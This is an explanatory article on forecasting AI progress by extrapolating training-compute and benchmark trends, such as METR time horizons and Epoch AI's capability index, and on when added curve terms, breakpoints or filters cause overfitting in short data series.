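# Extrapolating AI training compute and benchmark trends: when corrections to short data series help and when they overfit

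## What is being extrapolated, and what counts as a correction?

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster plots past measurements of AI models against the models' release dates, fits a line and extends it to predict future progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the main quantitative forecasting methods, alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and calculations of when computing power will match some reference point such as the human brain. Much of the data comes from the research organisations Epoch AI, which tracks computing power and test scores, and METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

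The records of training compute and benchmark scores are short, often 8 to 20 models, and forecasters often doubt that a straight line fits them well. So they add a bend, leave out an odd model, or allow for better training methods. A correction is anything a forecaster adds to or changes in a straight-line trend to account for past data. It usually improves the fit to those data, but it can make the forecast worse by overfitting, which means following chance variations in the old measurements that will not recur.

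Developers, officials and investors all use these forecasts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets one of its safety thresholds roughly at the point where AI compresses two years of AI research progress into one. In its safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, it treats the overall pace of capability gains as a way to rule this out, reasoning that if progress has not sped up at all, AI has probably not sped it up. Sarma and colleagues advise government planners to tie contingency plans to observable triggers, such as AI systems finishing multiweek software projects on their own. They also note the appeal of thresholds set in computing power, which officials can observe and administer fairly easily, but they consider computing power a crude guide to capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that the speed of AI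 progress underlies the large bets on AI infrastructure, and that METR's chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

### Training compute and the plain trend

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, released in late May 2020, and 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. It estimates that Google used 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023.

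On a chart with a linear scale, GPT-3's training compute would look close to zero next to Gemini Ultra's. Forecasters therefore plot the logarithm of compute, so that equal distances represent equal multiples and steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. A plain trend is such a line, log y = a + bt, where y is training compute and t is the release date in years. With base-2 logarithms, b is the number of doublings per year and 1/b is the doubling time in years.

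Training compute rose about 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is slightly more than six doublings in about 33 and a half months. Compute therefore doubled about every five and a half months, or grew about 4.5 times a year. Extending this trend by nine months, to December 2023, gives about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the estimate for Gemini Ultra. This is an out-of-sample test, meaning that it compares a fitted curve's predictions with data that weren't used to fit it, but it is a weak one because it has only one new point. Epoch AI's fits, which use far more models, give growth of 4 to 5 times a year between 2010 and May 2024.

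### Benchmarks and why they saturate

Compute is an input, so researchers use benchmarks to measure what models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Sarma and colleagues report about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 and over 86% for several models by 2024, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. A straight line through those two model scores passes 100%, the maximum possible score, within another year and a half.

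Epoch AI explains that models of very different ability can all score near 0% on a benchmark, or all near 100%. A benchmark separates models only in the middle of its range, and models now improve so quickly that they do not stay there long. Measuring a trend over many years therefore requires a measure that does not saturate.

### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person 3 seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, takes 8 hours.

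Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful attempts became the task's length. Where METR had no usable timings it relied on an expert's estimate, which Nguyen and Fithian say was the case for 29% of tasks in the later, 228-task version. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and for each model Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

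p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For each model, the fit gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is one half.

Suppose a model has h = 60 minutes and β = 1, with natural logarithms. The curve gives it an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in practice, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

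The last step fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long the AI works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

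Each point is also rather uncertain. In METR's revised estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Much of this error is common to all models, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single point. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

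*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a simple reason why a horizon might grow exponentially while ordinary scores flatten. Suppose a task consists of n independent steps, and the model fails at each step with probability ε. It completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which equals one half when n is about 0.69/ε. Raising the score per step from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles the horizon, from about 69 steps to about 138. Error typically falls as a power of training compute, so exponential growth in compute would bring exponential growth in the horizon. Real tasks are not strings of independent steps, so the argument is an idealisation. But if it is roughly right, the horizon trend depends on compute continuing to grow.

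### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks together

Epoch AI kept the ordinary benchmarks and put them on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, estimated from many benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assigned a capability C to every model, and a difficulty D and a slope α to every benchmark. They assumed that

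score = σ(α · (C − D))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, which has the same difficulty, 145.4, but a steeper slope. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 on the index would go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

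The tests can be joined because some models took more than one. If one model took an easy test and another took a hard one, the scores of models that took both show how far apart the tests are in difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated all the numbers at once from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so when the best models' scores rise in a straight line over time, that trend isn't built into the method.

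The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. A straight line in the index is therefore comparable to a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon, and forecasters fit the plain trend directly to the index score. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that rates of change and curvature on any such scale are meaningful only if the intervals are equal, as they are for degrees of temperature. The ECI's intervals come from its assumed S-shaped formula, so a bend in the trend could partly be a product of the formula.

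Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post on the statistics blog abstatisticalconsulting, describes it as using Epoch AI's methodology with additional information from Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

### Five kinds of correction

Curve terms let the trend line bend. A quadratic, y = a + bt + ct², has one more parameter than a straight line and can speed up or slow down, while an S-curve levels off at a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons and dates its inflection point, after which growth slows, to June 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* lists several other curves, including a power law and an exponential plus a constant.

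A breakpoint lets the slope of a trend line change at one date, with the line straight on either side. The forecaster has to estimate both the date and the second slope. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024. The capability of the best models rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, on the scale they used before Epoch AI introduced the current units.

Small changes of this kind change forecasts substantially. Kwa and colleagues saw signs that the doubling time of the horizon had fallen from about seven months to about four in 2024. The horizon would have to double six and a half times to grow from o3's 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours. It would reach that length in early 2029 if each doubling took seven months, or by mid-2027 if each took four.

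Exclusions and frontier filters change which models are in the data. Epoch AI left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of one compute trend because these game-playing systems used most of their training compute to simulate games. A frontier filter excludes models by rule, keeping only frontier models, which are those at or near the highest compute or capability when they were released. For compute, Epoch AI defines these as models that were among the ten largest at release. A stricter filter, the record-only series, keeps only models that beat every earlier model on the measure. Forecasters apply filters before fitting anything, so few would call them corrections, but a different filter can give a different slope.

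Measurement adjustments change the data points themselves. For example, METR went from 170 to 228 tasks, and Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations after using 25 for earlier launches. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, abstatisticalconsulting noted that the older models' AECI values also shifted slightly.

Some corrections add explanatory variables, which represent causes of the trend other than the passage of time. The most important is algorithmic progress, in which better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance over time. Ho and colleagues write capability as C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the gain from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

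Forecasters often combine the two causes into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference date. If developers use four times as much compute each year, and the compute needed for the same result falls to a sixth each year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. Compute has grown and methods have improved over the same years, so each is a confound for the other, meaning a second cause that changes along with the one under study and makes their effects hard to separate.

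### How many models the trends rest on

Kwa and colleagues fitted their first trend to 12 frontier models. METR later counted 17 record-setting models under its original task suite and 11 under the revised one. Ge and colleagues used 15 models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Only three of these cover the first four years of the curve, 2019 to 2022, while two are from 2023 and five each are from 2024 and 2025.

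Anthropic's series is even shorter. A comment under the post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, which gives a trend of about 13.6 AECI points a year based on 8 models.

Compute data are more plentiful. Epoch AI's database has estimates for hundreds of models, although far fewer were at the frontier. When Epoch AI searched these data for breaks, it rejected any breakpoint that left fewer than ten models on one side. A series of 15 could not have a breakpoint under that rule, because one side would always have seven models or fewer.

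## Why can a better fit to ten points give a worse forecast?

Adding a term to a curve never worsens its fit to past data. A quadratic whose extra coefficient is zero is a straight line, and least squares, the usual fitting method, gives a nonzero coefficient only if that brings the curve closer to the points. Part of the improvement may reflect a real bend in the trend, but the rest is overfitting to noise, such as measurement error or an unusually successful training run.

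### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives the decomposition as

expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + estimation variance

Noise variance is the scatter of individual models around the true trend, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the trend exactly. The other two parts describe what would happen if the forecaster repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh noise. Bias is the gap between the average forecast and the true trend. Estimation variance measures how widely the forecasts scatter around that average.

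A straight line fitted to a curved trend is biased. A quadratic removes that bias if the trend really is quadratic, but its extra coefficient must be estimated from the same few points, so its forecasts vary more. Shmueli observes that researchers seeking to explain something try to minimise bias, while forecasters should minimise the sum of bias and variance, so a wrong model sometimes predicts better than the correct one.

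### The forecast error of a fitted line

Suppose that the true trend is straight, and that each of n observations equals the trend plus independent noise with standard deviation s. Let x be the release date and y the logarithm of the quantity. The fitted line passes through the average date and the average value, so the forecast for a future date x0 is

forecast = mean of y + slope × (x0 − mean of x)

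Three errors contribute to the miss. The new observation has its own noise, with variance s². The mean of y has variance s²/n. The estimated slope has variance s²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the dates from their mean, and the forecast multiplies any error in the slope by the distance from the mean date to x0. Errors in the mean and in the slope are uncorrelated, so the variances add up:

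variance = s²[1 + 1/n + (x0 − mean)²/Sxx]

The last term grows with the square of the distance between the forecast date and the mean date. Suppose there is one model at each date from 1 to 10 and the forecast is for date 16. The mean date is 5.5, so the distance is 10.5, and Sxx is 82.5. The forecast variance is s²(1 + 0.1 + 1.34), which gives a standard error of about 1.56s.

A quadratic term adds 19.7s² to that variance and raises the standard error to about 4.7s, yet the two fits look alike over the past data. If the estimated curvature is wrong by one standard error, the fitted curve shifts by about half of s at each end of the series and by a third of s in the middle, but the forecast six steps past the end of the series shifts by 4.4s.

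The table compares the standard errors of four fits to the same ten points, as multiples of s. In the two rows with a bend, the forecaster knows the bend's date in advance.

| Fit to ten points | 1 step ahead | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.91 |
| Line with a bend halfway | 1.38 | 1.74 | 2.37 | 3.29 |
| Line with a bend at the eighth point | 1.75 | 2.75 | 4.40 | 6.68 |
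| Quadratic | 1.54 | 2.48 | 4.71 | 9.00 |

Adding a bend halfway through the data harms the forecast much less than adding a quadratic term, because the fitted line is straight beyond the last point. *Nonlinear regression*, a section of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, advises against extrapolating quadratic trends for this reason and recommends straight pieces joined at a bend. But a bend at the eighth of ten points harms the forecast nearly as much as a quadratic term, because only two later points determine the new slope. Recent bends are the kind AI forecasters most often want to add.

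If s is half a doubling, the 95% range six steps ahead is a factor of about 3.5 either way for the line and about 47 for the quadratic. These ranges allow for the forecaster also having to estimate s.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a real forecast from ten points, the GPT models among the 32 in METR's data. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of their 80% time horizons and extends it to the end of 2030. These models date from February 2019 to November 2025. If they were equally spaced, the end of 2030 would be just under seven steps after the last one, slightly further ahead than in the worked example.

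### Penalties for extra parameters

Extra parameters always improve the fit, so forecasters need to account for them when comparing curves. Ge and colleagues compared their S-curve with METR's exponential by the average squared error on past data, and conceded that this wasn't rigorous because their curve has more parameters. The standard method is to use an information criterion, a score that adds a penalty for the number of parameters to a measure of misfit, so lower scores are better.

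The best known is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. It estimates how much information is lost when a fitted model stands in for reality. As Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, explain, the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found that a model's fit to the data that produced it overstates its expected fit to new data. On the log-likelihood scale, the usual scale for measuring fit, the overstatement is approximately K, the number of estimated parameters. For least squares with normally distributed noise this leads to

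AIC = n log(σ̂²) + 2K

where σ̂² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n, and a residual is the gap between an observation and the fitted curve. K includes the noise variance, so it is 3 for a straight line and 4 for a quadratic.

Akaike's result holds for large samples. Hurvich and Tsai (1989) derived a correction for small samples, or for models whose parameters are numerous relative to the data. The corrected criterion is

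AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc unless n is more than about 40 times K. A quadratic would need about 160 data points to pass that threshold. They add that people often blame AIC for overfitting when they should have used AICc.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces AIC's 2K penalty with K log(n). Given enough data, BIC selects the simplest of the candidate models that come closest to the truth, whereas AIC is meant to select the model that will do best at the present sample size. With ten points, BIC is far more lenient than AICc, despite a reputation for strictness that comes from its penalty growing with n.

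| Criterion, with ten points | Penalty for a line | Penalty for a quadratic | Extra penalty | Fall in squared residuals needed to prefer the quadratic | Chance of preferring it when the truth is straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 6 | 8 | 2 | 18% | 25% |
| AICc | 10 | 16 | 6 | 45% | 5% |
| BIC | 6.9 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 21% | 22% |

The last column follows from the distribution of the residuals under independent normal noise. Under that assumption, a forecaster who chooses by BIC would add a bend to more than one in five straight trends. The gap between the AICc and BIC penalties shrinks quickly with more data. With 8 points, the extra penalty for a quadratic is 9.3 under AICc and 2.1 under BIC, but with 20 points it is 3.2 and 3.0.

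These criteria estimate how well a model would fit new observations from the same range of dates as the old ones, so they don't directly measure extrapolation error. Within that range, a quadratic term adds an average of only s²/10 to the variance in the ten-point example, compared with 19.7s² six steps ahead. The squared bias from leaving out a real quadratic term grows by the same factor, so the break-even point doesn't change, but wrongly including or omitting the term adds almost 200 times as much squared error. An out-of-sample test measures forecast error directly, and Epoch AI has compared growth curves this way.

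As a rougher guide, Burnham and Anderson also assume that a sample can support only about one reliable parameter for every 10 to 20 observations. Ten data points would then support one parameter at most, and even a straight-line trend has two parameters, an intercept and a slope.

### Why a searched-for breakpoint costs extra

Testing for a possible break in a trend is straightforward when the forecaster names its date before seeing the data. An F test compares the squared residuals with and without the break, and the forecaster rejects the unbroken trend if the break reduces them by more than chance usually would. But most forecasters choose the date by looking at the chart, which in effect means running the test at every plausible date and keeping the best result.

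The sup-F test allows for this. The forecaster calculates the F statistic at each candidate date and takes the largest, the supremum. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out how large that maximum tends to be when there is no break. The usual theory fails in that case because the model fits a break date that doesn't exist.

In a corrigendum under the same title, Andrews (2003) gives a 5% critical value of 3.79 for a change in one parameter at a date fixed at the midpoint of the sample, and 8.68 if the forecaster searches the middle 70% of the sample for the date. With a search, a change in slope must therefore be about three times its standard error to be significant, rather than twice. A search produces a value of 7.12 or more, nearly twice the fixed-date threshold, by chance one time in ten. When both the level and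 the slope may change, searching raises the threshold from 5.97 to 11.72.

These values are too low for short series. The econometrician Bruce Hansen shows how much this can matter in his lectures, *Structural Breaks* (2012). He tested a forecasting equation for US GDP for a break, using about 200 quarters of data, and Andrews's theory gave a p-value of 0.008. He then simulated many series with no break and with noise like that in the real one, and ran the same search on each. The p-value rose to 0.106, so the apparent break was no longer significant.

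Andrews's theory also requires explanatory variables that don't drift over time, which rules out a release date. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that his critical values perform poorly when explanatory variables are highly persistent or the size of the noise varies. Records of AI progress usually have both problems. Searching the middle 70% of ten points would also allow a break after the second model, and a separate line would fit the first two points perfectly. A forecaster with so few models should treat the published critical values as a minimum, and can repeat Hansen's exercise with simulated straight trends.

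Information criteria have the same problem. *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (Nakajima and Ninomiya, 2025) derives the correct AIC penalty for an estimated break date. The date alone adds 6, as much as three ordinary parameters, if the trend jumps at the break, but only the usual 2 if the two lines join. Both derivations assume that a change really occurred, so the penalty of 2 doesn't contradict the claim that searching for a break calls for a larger penalty.

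When a series has no real change, nearly any date fits about as well as any other, and a search for a change point picks the one that best fits the noise. *The development of an information criterion for Change-Point Analysis* (2015) calls this a "catastrophic failure" of AIC, because the criterion no longer estimates the information lost. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) reports that in practice AIC often finds substantially too many changes.

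Even with the lenient count, ten points provide little support for a break. Two joined lines have five parameters (an intercept, two slopes, the break date and the noise variance). Their AICc penalty is 15 points higher than a single line's, so the break must remove about 78% of the single line's squared residuals before it lowers AICc.

### Trying many corrections and reporting one

Forecasters search over other choices besides dates. Someone with three candidate curves, three frontier filters and one doubtful outlier to keep or drop has 18 possible analyses. If five independent corrections each have a 5% chance of looking significant on pure noise, the chance that at least one does is 23%. With ten corrections, it is 40%. Real corrections overlap, which lowers these chances, but forecasters rarely publish how many versions they tried.

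Many of these choices add nothing to the penalties. K is the number of parameters in the final curve, so it doesn't change when an analyst leaves out an AI model that lies far from the curve, even though leaving it out may improve the fit as much as adding another term would. The same is true of choosing a start date or a task suite after seeing the results.

Burnham and Anderson object to the usual practice of selecting one model and then calculating its error as if no other had been in the running. They cite the statistician Leo Breiman, who called this a "quiet scandal". Their alternative gives each model a weight proportional to exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the difference between its AICc and the lowest AICc in the set. The combined forecast is the weighted average, and its standard error is

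Σ weight × √(variance of that model's forecast + (that forecast − average)²)

Suppose a straight line through ten points predicts a rise of 10 doublings over the next six steps and a quadratic predicts 14, with residual noise of about half a doubling. The line has the better AICc by roughly 2 points, so it gets a weight of 75% and the quadratic gets 25%. The weighted average forecast is 11 doublings. Its standard error is 2.0 doublings, compared with 0.9 for the line, so reporting only the line's forecast would understate the error by more than half.

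Averaging helps only if the forecaster includes the versions they discarded. Burnham and Anderson advise choosing a small set of candidate models beforehand, on scientific grounds. They criticise analyses that fitted more than a million models to samples of 60 to 200.

### Ten points can hold less information than ten observations

The calculations so far assume independent noise of constant size. Data series on AI models violate this assumption in several ways, most of which make the usual standard errors too small.

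Successive models are often related. Of the ten GPT models in the forecast to 2030, four are versions of GPT-4 and another is GPT-4o. Models from one developer share data, methods and engineers, so if one does unusually well on METR's tasks, its successor probably will too. *Piecewise linear trends*, a set of notes on the forecasting blog Hyndsight, handles such series by fitting a trend with autocorrelated errors, which means each error is correlated with earlier ones.

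Even moderately correlated errors make a trend less certain than it looks. Suppose neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. Ten points then determine the average level of the series about as well as four independent ones. The true standard error of the slope rises by almost 40%, but the residuals are misleadingly small because the fitted line follows the errors that neighbouring points share. A forecaster could estimate the correlation and allow for it, but that means estimating another parameter from the same ten points.

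Series that include only record scores raise a separate problem because models with lucky measurements are more likely to enter them. Suppose several equally capable models come out in one period, each measured with independent noise of standard deviation s. The highest score will average 0.56s above their true level if there are two models, and 1.54s above it if there are ten. If developers release more models every year, the record rises faster than ability does.

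The filter also removes disappointing results, so the remaining points lie closer to a smooth rising line than the full set would. The forecaster therefore underestimates s and every error calculated from it. A record-only series may still be the right choice for forecasting the best available score, but its scatter is a poor guide to measurement error.

Finally, measurement error grows as models approach the top of a test's range. The S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index flattens near 100%, so an error of one percentage point in a score of 95% shifts the estimated capability about five times as much as the same error in a score of 50%. Random sampling error in the score is smaller near the ceiling, but the standard error of the capability estimate is still more than twice as large at 95% as at 50%. METR's time horizons have the same weakness, because few tasks in the suite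 are long enough to challenge the best models.

The least certain points are therefore usually the newest, which influence a forecast most. In the ten-point example, overestimating the last model by one doubling raises a straight line's forecast six steps ahead by two-thirds of a doubling. It raises a quadratic's forecast by three doublings, and that of a line with a bend at the eighth point by three and a half. Giving uncertain points less weight reduces this error but also leaves less information about recent change.

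### When the plain trend is wrong

The arguments above against corrections apply only when the true trend is close to straight. If the pace has changed, a plain trend is biased. Suppose a quantity doubles once per step for the first half of a ten-point series and twice per step from then on. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all ten points rises by 1.5 doublings per step. Six steps after the last point, its forecast is four doublings too low, or a factor of 16.

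More data from the same period won't fix this. With a hundred models instead of ten, the forecaster would estimate the wrong line very precisely, and the forecast would still be about four doublings too low. The standard error would shrink towards the noise of a single observation and wouldn't reveal the problem. Aptech's *Structural Breaks*, a guide from a statistical software company, quotes Hansen's 2001 remark that structural change can be "quite perilous to ignore".

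Whether a correction improves a forecast depends on the size of the real change relative to the noise. In the ten-point example, a quadratic forecasts better on average than a straight line once the true curvature exceeds the standard error of its estimate. If the trend instead bends at a known date halfway through the series, modeling the bend improves the forecast on average once the slope changes by more than about 0.45s per step.

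Such changes are hard to detect. If the true curvature is twice its standard error, a straight line typically misses by 9.0s six steps ahead and a quadratic by only 4.7s. Yet AICc would select the quadratic only about four times in ten, while BIC would select it about three times in four. BIC's lighter penalty helps when the trend does bend, but it also leads to fitting curves to straight trends. With ten points, no penalty avoids both missing real bends and fitting false ones.

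Hansen points out that sup-F tests have little power to detect breaks near the end of a sample, which is the critical period for forecasting. He finds no good theory of how to forecast after a break. He cites a result by the economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann that the best estimation window includes all the data after the break and some from before it. The older observations add some bias but reduce the variance. But Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations showed little gain from elaborate rules for choosing the window, and Hansen recommends using only the data after the estimated break.

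Sarma and colleagues make the same criticism of AI forecasts, writing that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and so can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Ho and colleagues, for example, extrapolated a plain trend of 0.55 capability units a year to project a rise of 1.65 units in the three years to October 2028. They translated the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

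Even that wide interval doesn't account for a slowdown, or for a speed-up if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. Ho and colleagues caution that their method can't predict either, because it ignores what drives the trend. The faster rate they measured after April 2024 would give a rise of about 2.07 units over the same three years. By their conversion, the difference equals almost two more doublings of the time horizon.

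A short series can't show which error is the greater risk, so the case for a correction has to come partly from outside the data. Burnham and Anderson insist that an analysis can't rest on "just the numbers", and Hansen tells forecasters to combine the tests with economic judgment. A known change in how developers train models is better evidence for a breakpoint than a date found by searching the chart, if the forecaster would have chosen the date of that change without seeing the scores.

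## How has the measured growth of training compute changed as data and corrections were added?

Researchers have re-estimated the growth of training compute several times since 2018, each time with more models and different corrections. The estimated doubling times range from about three to ten months. Enough years have passed to compare most of these estimates with the growth that followed.

### OpenAI's 2018 estimate

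Most later analyses start from OpenAI's 2018 blog post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. AlexNet was a 2012 image classifier that helped popularise deep learning, and AlphaGo Zero was a Go-playing system that DeepMind published in October 2017. OpenAI picked 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers published enough detail to estimate it. Compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, and the trend doubled every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold a year.

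OpenAI aimed for compute estimates accurate only to within a factor of two or three, and some needed large adjustments. For Google's translation system GNMT, OpenAI multiplied the calculated figure by about 32 because the production model had trained on far more data.

The post called it a mistake to be confident that the trend would end in the short term, but the trend had already begun to fail. A 300,000-fold increase puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Extending the trend from there to GPT-3's release in May 2020 gives about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 250 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

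### Three eras and a class of large models

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems dating back to 1952. Each had to advance the state of the art and be notable, for instance by having over 1,000 citations or historical importance. Sevilla and colleagues used their own judgement for models from 2020 onwards, which were too new for that test.

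They then corrected the data by dropping five systems with unusually low compute and, from late 2015, putting systems with unusually high compute in a separate large-scale class. A system belonged to this class if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for systems published within two years of it. They chose this threshold to match the systems they had already picked by eye.

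Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months for 72 regular models. Compute for the 16 large-scale models started 10 to 100 times higher but grew more slowly, doubling every 9.9 months (95% interval: 7.7 to 17.1 months).

Lowering the threshold enough to expand the class from 20 models to 32 lengthened its doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The slope was therefore not very sensitive to the threshold, but that doesn't show that the class was real, and Sevilla and colleagues said they weren't confident that it was.

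They also examined why their result differed from OpenAI's and found that the main reason was the period covered, not OpenAI's small sample. Over nearly the same years, 31 models from their own dataset, about twice OpenAI's sample, gave a similar doubling time of 3.7 months. Among the seven large-scale models from September 2015 to December 2017, compute doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.5, and the fitted line explained 95% of the variation. Over the next four years, compute for 15 large-scale models doubled only every 8.7 months, which was outside the interval a forecaster would have calculated at the end of 2017 despite the close fit.

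In the same data, the estimated doubling time also depends heavily on whether the fitted trend is allowed to jump. For all models together, Sevilla and colleagues found doubling times of 3.7 months before December 2017 and 4.5 months afterwards, but 5.7 months for the whole period. Fitted growth is slower over the whole period than in either part because the second line starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, well below the 10²¹ FLOP where the first ends.

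### Epoch AI's 2024 update

By May 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates. Across all notable models since 2010, compute had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), doubling about every 5.9 months. That agreed with the 2022 estimate. For models released since February 2022 alone, the estimate was a factor of 4.4 a year, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8, so two years of new data could hardly have contradicted the old trend.

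Epoch AI replaced the large-scale class with a simpler frontier filter, the ten largest models at any time. A single trend line fitted to these models shows training compute growing by a factor of 5.3 a year. A line with a bend at the start of 2018 gives a factor of 4.2 a year afterwards, with an interval of 3.6 to 4.9. This fit leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3.

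The strength of the evidence for the bend depends on the test. Adding the bend lowers the Bayesian information criterion by 21 points, which is strong evidence by that standard. Epoch AI also used cross-validation, in which the analyst repeatedly fits the curve to nine tenths of the data and predicts the remaining tenth. The bend reduced the average squared error in that test only from 0.53 to 0.51. For Google DeepMind's largest models, the two tests gave opposite results. The information criterion was 34 points lower with a break and a jump than with a straight line, but the cross-validation error rose from 1.37 to 1.50, and Epoch AI kept the straight line. Cross-validation is an easier test than forecasting, because most of the held-out models fall between models in the fitted data in time.

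A test for recent acceleration, which allowed one bend in the series of all notable models, gave a recent growth rate of 5.6 times a year, with an interval from 3.9 to over 100,000. In some of the resampled datasets, the best-fitting bend came as late as October 2023, leaving only a few months of releases to determine the new slope.

Training compute for language models had grown much faster, by a factor of 9.5 a year since mid-2017. Epoch AI attributed this to language models starting small and catching up with the largest systems in other fields. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to a factor of about 5 a year after mid-2020, when GPT-3 came out. Extending the faster trend would have assumed that this one-off catch-up would continue.

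In its most demanding check, Epoch AI fitted growth rates only to models released before GPT-3. Training compute grew 3.2 times a year across all notable models and 6.9 times a year across frontier models. Starting from GPT-3, these rates predict between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. This range is wide, but it contains the estimate for GPT-4 of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The 2026 figures and what survived

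The newest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. The training compute of the five largest language models at any time has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. For all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI finds growth by a factor of 4.7 a year (with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2), based on 428 models up to September 2025.

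Training compute doubled roughly every two years until around 2010, and has doubled about every six months since. This change in growth rate has still appeared each time the data were extended. Dating it to 2010 or to 2012 makes almost no difference to the later growth rate.

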